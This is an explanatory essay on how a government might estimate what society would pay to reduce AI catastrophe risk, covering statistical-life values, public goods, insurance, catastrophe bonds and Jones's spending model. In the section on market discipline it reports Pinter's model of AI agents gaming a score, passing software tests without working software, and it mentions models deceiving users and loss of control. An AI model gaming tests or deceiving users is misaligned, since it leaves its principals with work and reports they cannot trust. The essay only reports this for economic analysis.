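# How to Infer What Society Would Pay to Reduce Future AI Harm When No Market Prices It

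## What does it mean for a society to be willing to pay for safety?

Governments decide every year how much to spend on protecting people from traffic accidents, floods, dirty air and disease. Economists advise them to base the amount on willingness to pay, which is the most that a person or a whole society would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. For traffic and fire, analysts can estimate this from what people buy. A finance ministry setting a budget for AI safety has no such purchases to study, because nobody sells protection from a future AI catastrophe.

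An AI catastrophe is an event in which misuse of AI, or loss of control over it, kills a large share of humanity or permanently disempowers it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives an example of each cause. Someone could use AI to invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or a superintelligent AI could itself be the danger. Governments spend on AI safety to make such an event less likely, or less deadly if it happens. They fund evaluation (tests of what a model can do, ideally before its release), research, monitoring of systems already in use, and preparedness, such as emergency plans and medical supplies. The research described in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* includes work on getting very powerful systems to do what people intend, on understanding how neural networks behave, and on the norms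 and institutions that should govern AI.

A ministry can easily estimate what all this would cost, since researchers have salaries and computing time has a price, but it will have trouble estimating the benefits.

### Finding out what people would pay

The standard official method for weighing the two sides is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with its benefits, both expressed in money. A household does something similar when it asks whether $3,000 of insulation will save it more than $3,000 in heating. US federal agencies must do this analysis for any regulation that would affect the economy by $100 million or more, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. A policy passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs, even if some people lose by it. The winners must gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, but they don't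 have to actually do so.

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual on appraising public spending, instructs officials to start from market prices when valuing both costs and benefits. For a power station, the costs include land and engineers' wages, and the benefit is the electricity, valued at the price it sells for. Where there is no market price, or the price is misleading, officials have to use other methods, which the manual ranks by reliability.

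The better-regarded fallback is revealed preference, which analysts infer from what people or governments choose rather than what they say. For example, if similar houses cost more near a park, the difference shows roughly what buyers will pay for green space, even though it isn't sold separately. Similarly, someone who buys a $25 smoke detector reveals that a lower risk of dying in a fire is worth at least $25 to them, though it might be worth $200. A neighbour who decides not to buy one reveals that the reduction in risk is worth less than $25 to him. With enough buyers and enough prices, analysts can estimate the value more precisely. According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies mostly use wages instead, looking at how much extra employers have to pay people to do dangerous jobs.

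A stated preference is one that analysts infer from answers to survey questions about hypothetical choices. For example, a bus company might ask passengers whether they would pay 20 cents more per ticket for seat belts. The UK government uses such surveys to value health outcomes, but it warns that the answers are often biased or inconsistent and tells officials to use them only when robust data on actual behaviour is unavailable. Shulman and Thornley note, however, that European agencies tend to rely on surveys to value reductions in the risk of death.

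Many surveys about AI don't measure willingness to pay. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses as a comparison a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement mentioned no amount, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree with it, so the poll counts someone who would pay $5 a year for this priority the same as someone who would pay $5,000.

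### The value of a statistical life

When a policy reduces the risk of death, the usual unit for measuring its benefit is the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population would pay for small risk reductions that together are expected to prevent one death.

1. Take 100,000 people and offer each of them a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in their risk of dying over the next year.
2. Suppose they would pay $100 each on average. The group would then pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million.
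3. Since 100,000 people each face a risk that is lower by 1 in 100,000, the group can expect one death fewer that year.

So the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. You can get the same figure more directly by dividing what one person would pay by the risk reduction: $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million.

Nobody in this example has put a price on a particular person. The group doesn't know whose death it has prevented, and the figure doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death. The EPA considered the term "value of a statistical life" misleading and proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, expressed in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. In those units, the $10 million becomes $10 per person, which sounds less like the price of a life but has the same policy implications.

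US agencies use values near this round number. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their analysis. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The British equivalent is called the value of a prevented fatality. The UK government points out that leaving it out of an appraisal would "effectively treat human safety as having zero value".

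The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks. EPA regulations typically lower a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 at most. People who would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 would not necessarily pay 10,000 times as much, or $1 million, to remove a risk of 1 in 10, if only because few of them have that much money.

### Adding up a society's willingness to pay

Unlike a smoke detector, which protects the household that buys it, a lower risk of AI catastrophe protects everyone, including people who paid nothing towards it. This makes it a public good, meaning a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one outside his house, he can't stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and her use of it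 leaves no less light for him.

How much of such a good should a society buy? The economist Paul Samuelson gave the rule its mathematical form in 1954, building on Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. Take the next unit of the good, add up what every citizen would pay for it, and buy it if the sum is more than it costs. Carry on until the sum has fallen to the cost of one more unit. If w₁ is what the first citizen would pay for that last unit, w₂ what the second would pay, and so on up to citizen n, the right quantity is the one at which

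w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = cost of one more unit.

Suppose a country has three citizens, Ana, Ben and Chloe. Safety comes in $60 units, each of which lowers the risk of a disaster by the same small amount. Each citizen would pay less for a second unit than for the first, because paying for the first leaves less money for everything else and the most worrying part of the risk is already gone.

| Unit of safety | Ana would pay | Ben would pay | Chloe would pay | Sum | Cost |
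|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $55 | $40 | $25 | $120 | $60 |
| Second | $45 | $30 | $15 | $90 | $60 |
| Third | $35 | $20 | $5 | $60 | $60 |
| Fourth | $25 | $10 | $0 | $35 | $60 |

The country should buy three units and spend $180. Acting alone, the citizens would buy none, since even Ana values the first unit at less than $60. Their valuations have to be added up because all three get the same quantity of safety but value it differently. This isn't necessary for bread, since each citizen can buy as many loaves as he or she likes at the same price.

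Who should pay is a separate question. If the country splits the $180 equally, Chloe pays $60 for protection worth $45 to her, while Ana pays $60 for protection worth $135 to her. Ana could cover Chloe's $15 loss and still be better off, and the budget passes a cost-benefit test even if she doesn't.

Bergstrom (1993) stresses in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that the rule also assumes taxes cost citizens no more than the money collected. If taxes discourage people from working, so that raising $1 costs citizens $1.20, then a $60 unit of safety costs them $72, and the country should buy only two units.

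The value of a statistical life is the same sum, taken over 100,000 citizens instead of three. If a public programme lowers each citizen's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and each would pay $100 for that, the total is $10 million. The programme is worth having at any cost below that total. A real ministry has no table of what each citizen would pay for a lower risk of AI catastrophe. It can't observe those amounts, so it has to estimate them from other evidence.

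### Who would be harmed

Ana, Ben and Chloe are all alive and live in the same country. An AI catastrophe would also harm people in other countries and people not yet born, and a ministry has to decide whether to add columns for them to the table.

People alive now are the simplest case. The catastrophe could kill them, so they have a selfish reason to pay, and they have money to pay with.

Another group is the people who will be born whether or not a government acts today. If a catastrophe would come in 2035, a child born in 2030 would die in it at the age of five, but can't pay for anything now. This group is fairly small when the danger is close. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Most of the rest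 would go to people born between those years, and their share grows the further off the catastrophe is.

Finally, some people will exist only if the world avoids the catastrophe. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing harms a person, and Shulman and Thornley observe that many people reject the view that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They add that a government acting on that view would have to impose extreme costs on people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk. A ministry can't avoid the dispute by asking what these possible people would pay, but it can ask what living people would pay on their behalf. This is altruistic willingness to pay, the amount people would pay to uphold a moral commitment, such as care for future generations, apart from any benefit to themselves.

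The kind of catastrophe matters here as well as the date. If AI disempowered humanity for good but killed nobody, children would still be born in 2040. They would then belong with the people who exist either way, and the harm to them would be a worse life. (Strictly speaking they would be different individuals, since any upheaval on that scale changes who has children with whom.)

Jones handles the problem by giving future generations a separate term, which is zero in the main calculation, so a reader can see how much of the budget rests on the interests of the living. The size of the budget is quite sensitive to whether future generations are counted. If the table included a fourth citizen, not yet born, who would value every unit of safety at $30, the sum for the fourth unit would rise from $35 to $65, and the country should buy that unit.

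Borders have a similar effect. The UK government defines the social value of a proposal as the value it brings to UK residents. If Chloe lives abroad and Ana and Ben's government applies that definition, the sum for the third unit drops to $55 and the government buys only two units, even though the third would make Chloe safer too.

### Why willingness to pay is not yet a budget

How much a society should spend on reducing a risk depends on how much it cares about the risk and on mitigation effectiveness, which is how much a given amount of spending lowers the probability or severity of harm. A society may be right to spend little on a risk it cares about a great deal if the spending would do little to reduce it.

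Suppose a country's citizens would together pay $100 billion to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and proportionately less for smaller reductions. A $10 billion programme that lowers it by half a point is worth $50 billion to them, so the government should fund it. If another $10 billion programme lowers it by only a twentieth of a point, it is worth $5 billion and the government should turn it down, even though the citizens care just as much about the catastrophe. If no programme reduced the risk, the right budget would be zero. In about a third of the 10 million simulations that Jones ran, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it, though most of the simulations justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the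 right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

A safety measure's effectiveness also depends on what the government has already bought. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that such a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The overall risk is then 1%. Paying laboratories to do safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that detects new pathogens in wastewater would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk to 0.5%. Both together would reduce it to 0.25%, so the first measure bought removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. If citizens would pay $100 billion per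 point here too, the first is worth $50 billion and the second $25 billion. At $30 billion each, the government should buy one but not both.

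## Why does no market put a price on future AI harm?

The $100 billion per percentage point in these examples is invented. No market can supply a real figure, and some of the reasons also undermine the substitutes that economists and insurers have proposed.

### Nobody gains by buying safety alone

Suppose a laboratory in a country of 300 million people could run a $1 billion programme that lowers everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If each person would pay $100 for that, as in the earlier example, the programme is worth $30 billion. The laboratory tries to fund it by asking everyone for a voluntary contribution of $4.

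A citizen who thinks this over will see that her $4 makes no practical difference. If enough other people pay, the programme goes ahead and protects her anyway, and if they don't, her $4 isn't enough to fund it. So she keeps her money, most of her neighbours do the same, and the programme fails even though they value it at thirty times its cost. An economist who looked only at the subscriptions would conclude that they hardly value it.

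If one AI developer publishes a way to stop its models from deceiving users, its rivals can adopt it without sharing the cost. Economists call this free-riding. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, that free-riding leaves safety research "chronically underfunded" across the industry.

### People not yet born cannot trade

People sometimes act for future buyers without meaning to. A landowner may plant oaks that he won't live to fell, because he can sell the half-grown wood to someone who plans to resell it. The price that timber is expected to fetch in 2100 therefore affects what the planter can sell the wood for. This works only because the owner can keep other people out of the wood. Someone who lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2035 has nothing to sell to the people of 2060, who will benefit whether they pay or not.

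A government can make later generations pay by borrowing now and leaving them the debt, but it would still have to guess how much they would be willing to pay. It can observe only living people, and even their purchases may not show how much they care about later generations, since a person might give nothing alone but accept a tax that everyone has to pay.

### A company cannot lose more than it has

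Suppose an AI developer is worth $400 billion, and there is a 1% chance that its next model will cause $5 trillion of damage, mostly to people who have never dealt with the company. The expected damage is 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion. A court can take at most everything the company owns, so the company's expected loss is only 1% × $400 billion = $4 billion. If a safety measure that removes the risk costs $10 billion, society should want it, but a company that looks only at its profits won't buy it.

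The company also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. Cutting the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would spare the public $4 trillion, but the company goes bankrupt either way. (Its managers might pay for the safety measure because they would like to stay alive, but damages awards don't measure that.)

To get around this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a developer causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. Trout and colleagues discuss this proposal. Suppose the flaw that creates the 1% risk also has a 20% chance of causing a $1 billion accident instead.

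1. The catastrophe would leave $5 trillion − $400 billion = $4.6 trillion of damage unpaid.
2. The expected value of that unpaid damage is 1% × $4.6 trillion = $46 billion.
3. The court only gets its chance if the smaller accident happens, so it has to charge $46 billion ÷ 20% = $230 billion.

The company can afford $230 billion, and its expected bill rises from about $4 billion to about $50 billion, so it now has a reason to buy the $10 billion measure. The method could even apply to extinction risks, because the company pays while courts and victims still exist.

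This approach needs warning shots to be fairly common. If the smaller accident had only a 5% chance of happening, the court would have to charge $920 billion, which the company doesn't have. The court would also have to know the probabilities and put a dollar value on the catastrophe, including the lives lost. It would probably base that value on something like the value of a statistical life, so liability would make the developer face society's willingness to pay but wouldn't help anyone discover it. Legal scholars disagree about whether larger punitive damages are a good idea, since limiting them would make liability easier to insure.

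### How far ordinary prices restrain AI

Markets may restrain badly behaved AI somewhat even where nobody sells safety. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and a score that the owner doesn't care about, such as passing a software test without writing working software. The agent splits its capacity between useful work and raising the score.

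If agents misdirect more capacity, firms have less use for human engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents' objective includes profit, they move some capacity back to useful work.

This restraint is only partial. As agents misdirect more capacity across the economy, an event that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Investors account for this risk when they value a firm, but each investor treats it as fixed. With 10,000 equal firms, each is responsible for one ten-thousandth of the misdirected capacity, and most of the harm from its share falls on others. In one numerical example, firms install 1 unit of AI capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people.

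The shared risk also weakens the restraint. A disaster would cut profits but not the agent's score, so useful work counts for less when a disaster is more likely. Expectations can then become self-fulfilling. With one set of parameters, an economy can settle with either 3% or 87% of its capacity misdirected.

In the model's two-sector version, the result that markets build too much AI can reverse. Suppose one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers need both. More AI capacity in the device sector produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software agents then have a stronger incentive to do useful work, and this can outweigh any extra misdirected capacity in the device sector. Pinter tested 27 variations of the parameters in such an example, and in 25 of them a small expansion of one sector made people better off. A tax on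 AI capacity in that sector would make people worse off, at least in the main example, although a small equal tax on both sectors helped in all 27 cases. The reversal disappears if consumers can easily substitute one good for the other.

These results come from a stylised economy in which the common loss destroys income but kills nobody. The gap arises because an investor can price his exposure to a shared danger quite accurately and still ignore his own contribution to it, and that reason also applies to AI catastrophe.

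### What insurers will and won't cover

An insurance premium is the nearest thing to what the ministry wants, because it is a price for bearing a risk, but insurers can set one only for certain kinds of risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a classic list of criteria: losses should be accidental, the insurer should be able to assess their probability and severity, and the largest possible loss should have a limit. Car accidents meet all of these. For an AI catastrophe, insurers have no past record from which to estimate the probability, and the losses wouldn't be independent. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

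By one estimate, private insurers could absorb AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. A $20 billion payout would cover 0.4% of the $5 trillion in the example above. Under the US scheme for nuclear accidents, private insurers likewise cover only the first part of the loss, roughly $500 million. The nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. So there is no market price for most of the damage in a very large disaster.

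Insurers haven't put a clear price on smaller AI harms either. Many existing policies cover AI harms without mentioning AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that brokers generally expected these policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. As of March 2026, insurers weren't charging for this "silent coverage", which made up over 90% of their exposure to AI agents, according to an estimate that Trout and colleagues cite.

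Insurers have since begun to remove cover for AI harm. Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered exclusions for generative AI since January 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). The broadest of the three forms removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and the regulated part of the market offered no replacement product. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability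 policies.

So far, exclusions have replaced a hidden price with no price. They are weak evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe, since the same forms exclude both a chatbot's libel and a collapsed building. Some insurers may cover AI for an extra premium, as a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed expects. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for dedicated cover. Such premiums would reflect what businesses might owe to people now alive, but not harm to later generations, who can't claim on a policy.

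### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers, and catastrophe bonds already let them take on hurricane risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a fund, and an AI developer would pay them interest. If a predefined AI disaster occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Developers with better safety ratings would pay less interest.

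The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand another four to six times that for taking on such an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay them 10% (2% + 4 × 2%) to 14% (2% + 6 × 2%) a year. If five developers paid $10 million a year each, the $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Even $500 million is only 0.01% of $5 trillion, though the proposal envisages a market of $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

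A real bond would at least replace the assumed 2% with a number investors had backed with their own money. That number would still be hard to interpret, because most of the interest compensates investors for uncertainty. Some of it also compensates them for bad timing, since a disaster that triggered the bond would probably make their AI shares fall sharply too. Unsold bonds could mean that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed, as AI Frontiers suggests, but they could equally mean that investors didn't understand the trigger. Trout and colleagues doubt that the bonds would reveal much by themselves, because AI companies know much more about their systems than outsiders do.

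A related proposal for AI "risk bonds" would let each developer define the event that makes investors lose their money. Investors would demand more interest if the definition was vague. These bonds might suit misbehaviour by current systems, but they face the same size limits for a catastrophe.

### Contracts that pay after the end

Suppose an insurer offers a policy that pays $10 million if humanity dies out before 2040, and everyone agrees that the chance of this is 1%. The expected payout is $100,000, but nobody would pay even a dollar for the policy, because no policyholder would be alive to spend the money. The insurer could sell it for a dollar, since it would never have to pay a claim.

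Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, express this with the standard formula for the price of an asset:

price today = expected value of (M × payoff),

where M is how much an extra dollar will be worth to people at the time of the payoff, compared with a dollar now. After extinction M is zero, so it doesn't matter how large the payoff is. Permanent disempowerment needn't make M zero, but a contract is still worth little if no court can enforce it.

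The same problem affects prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. A price of 30 cents normally suggests that traders see a probability of about 30%. But a contract that pays $1 in 2040 if humanity has survived should sell for the same amount as a safe bond that pays $1 in 2040, because both pay $1 in every future where anyone can spend it. The contract therefore trades as if survival were certain, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. Forecasting platforms that award points instead of money have the same problem, since nobody would be left to award points after an extinction.

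Prediction markets could work better for disasters that most people survive, such as an AI accident that kills 1,000 people before 2030. The ministry would learn a probability from such a market, but it would still have to decide what preventing the deaths was worth.

### Do interest rates show fear of extinction?

Andrews and Farboodi show that the problem arises whenever you compare two assets that pay out at the same date. Extinction risk could still affect interest rates, which measure the price of later money in terms of money now. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that fear of extinction and hope of explosive growth should both raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to die soon or to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest.

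A simplified textbook formula shows the logic:

r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero, γ is 2 and g is 1%, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 4% if people come to expect either a 1% yearly chance of extinction or growth of 1.5% instead of 1%, so the ministry can't tell from the rate alone which change people expect.

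In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Later evidence has made this less clear. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Their yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

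In a simple version of the model, the average release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome could be extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. It would be odd if news of faster AI progress had reassured investors about extinction this much. If the drops in probability were permanent, thirty of them would add up to almost three points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 3%.

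There are other explanations for the falls in interest rates. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the falls mean that investors expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss the possibility that AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that competition for wealth before AI arrives could instead push rates up, without any fear of extinction. The falls may not be general. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that rates rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that the total effect of all releases was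 hard to distinguish from zero.

So interest rates show at most that investors take transformative AI seriously. Even a perfect reading of δ would give a probability, not the amount investors would pay to lower it. It would also reflect only investors' concern for themselves and their heirs. A government needn't discount harm to later generations at the rate bondholders earn.

### Insuring against being left behind

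People might also survive advanced AI but end up poorer. An investor can partly insure against this by buying shares in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea. AI agents wrote the paper from Chen's outline, except for the preface and most of an appendix. In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by 25%. AI shares pay off just when households need the money, which raises the price of the shares. If such a leap has a 1% chance each year, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

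The insurance is incomplete because much of the gain goes to founders' stakes, private companies and firms that don't exist yet, none of which households can buy. Chen's model also suggests that a cautious household might rationally want to block AI development that would raise total output, although according to the preface this result holds only without extinction risk.

In this model, the high price of AI shares is a poor measure of the danger of AI, because extinction risk lowers that price. If a fifth of the leaps led to extinction, AI shares would cost only 1.7 times as much as other shares, because they would be worthless after extinction. The premium on AI shares measures demand for protection against losing income.

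### What small harms can tell us about large ones

Trout and colleagues support market solutions but say that no institution can insure extinction. They argue that covering risks correlated with extinction may still help to control them. This seems right if the same weaknesses cause small and large accidents. Insurers have improved safety before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and its mark became a condition of getting insurance.

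Prices for smaller harms could also help to estimate the expected cost of larger ones. Suppose insurers' premiums imply a 10% yearly chance of a $1 billion AI accident. If accidents become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in damage, a $1 trillion accident has a yearly chance of 0.01% and an expected cost of $100 million a year. If they become only three times rarer, the chance is about 0.37% and the expected cost is $3.7 billion a year. A premium for $10 billion accidents would help to show which pattern is right, because it would imply a yearly chance of about 1% in the first case and 3% in the second. The ministry would then have to assume that the pattern continues to accidents a hundred times larger than any that insurers have priced. The pattern might not continue, because losing control of an AI system could have quite different causes from the accidents that produce ordinary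 claims.

Premiums may be more useful for judging how well mitigations work. If insurers find that developers who allow outside testing have 20% fewer claims, and lower those developers' premiums to match, the ministry learns something about how effective testing is. It would still need another source to find out what citizens would pay for that effect.

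## Can the value people put on their own lives be used instead?

Several economists have used the value of a statistical life, which governments infer from people's choices about their own safety, to work out how much to spend on preventing catastrophes.

### From wages to a value of life

Suppose two warehouse jobs require the same hours and skills, but in the second, 1 more worker in every 10,000 dies each year. The second job also pays $1,000 a year more. Someone who takes it accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $1,000, which implies a value of $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million per life.

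Real jobs differ in many ways besides danger, so economists collect data on large numbers of workers and estimate an equation like this one:

yearly wage = a + b × (yearly risk of death) + effects of education, experience, industry and so on.

The number b is the value of a statistical life. If b is $10 million, an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death adds $1,000 to the wage. Shulman and Thornley give servicing nuclear reactors and flying new planes as examples of risky work that pays more.

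Purchases of safety equipment yield a value of life in the same way. If an airbag costs $300 and lowers the buyer's risk of dying by 1 in 20,000 over the life of the car, anyone who buys it implicitly values the reduction at $6 million or more per life.

The wage method can give a value that is too high or too low. Dangerous jobs are often dirty and noisy too, and if the equation leaves this out, b will be too high because it includes the extra pay for dirt and noise. People who don't much mind danger are also the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their wages may understate the extra pay that others would want. Workers may also misjudge the risk, or have no safer job to choose.

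### Official values in 2025 and 2026

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect in March 2026, gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department still uses the method it adopted in 2013 and adjusts the result for inflation and real incomes, so the increase isn't new evidence about how people feel about danger.

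British officials more often value years of life. *Cost Benefit Analysis* (Livermore, 2025), a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question, gives the value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health, as £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. At that rate, the death of someone with 40 healthy years left would be a loss of £2.8 million before discounting. The 2026 edition of the government's appraisal manual did not change the analytical foundations, according to the London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*.

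The health service uses a lower figure. NICE (2026), the body that decides which medicines are worth their cost to the health service, now applies a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) gives the previous range as £20,000 to £30,000, and notes that the health department uses £70,000 when it appraises policies. A ministry that applied NICE's threshold to AI safety would therefore value each QALY at half the department's figure or less.

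On 12 January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in a rule on gas turbines that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its earlier practice had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics in a post that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits, ABC News (2026) reported. But W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the official method, told Carrier Management (2026) that valuing the expected lives saved at zero was unprecedented and would undermine the rationale for all safety regulation.

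The EPA has decades of data on what dirty air does to people. If its estimates are still too uncertain to express in dollars, then any estimate of deaths from an AI catastrophe surely is too, and a ministry that followed the same rule would leave those deaths out of its calculation.

Another agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, dropped a 2024 policy of valuing children's lives at up to about $26 million, twice the adult figure, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. An AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages, and about a fifth of Americans are under 18, so the policy would have raised the estimated benefit of preventing such a catastrophe by about a fifth.

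### Jones's model

Jones reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). He then asks how much of their income people should give up to reduce the risk, given that spending can remove only part of it.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and mitigation. A single danger of extinction arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. If the person survives it, he or she goes on to enjoy the rest of a normal life. The person should keep adding to mitigation until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if spent on consumption:

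u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar of mitigation lowers the probability of extinction, and βV is the value of the rest of the person's life, discounted slightly because it comes later. If a life is worth $10 million, the last dollar each person spends on mitigation should lower the risk by 1 in 10 million.

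Jones rearranges this into a condition on s, the share of income that goes to mitigation:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

He then puts in deliberately cautious numbers.

1. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%.
2. The risk of extinction is 1%.
3. The value of life is $10 million ÷ $56,000, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption.

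The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and s is also about 1.8%, because 1 − s is close to 1.

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve on which the first dollars do the most good:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of it that spending could remove, and α determines how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so no amount of spending could bring the risk below 0.5%. Jones chooses α so that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

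With these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, and the risk falls to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
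| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the share of the risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where the best amount was zero fell to 12.8%.

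### When the best amount is zero

In the model it is best to spend nothing when even the first dollar of mitigation does less good than a dollar of consumption. Jones's approximate condition for this is

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

The first term, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove. T is the number of years before the danger arrives. WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. To calculate it, Jones takes a 40-year-old who will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives, so that the life is worth $7.5 million instead of $10 million. After discounting, this is about 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is 0.5%, so WTP is 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years.

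The baseline therefore gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The best amount to spend would be zero if mitigation were five times less effective, which would make the product 0.6, or if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, which would make it 0.3.

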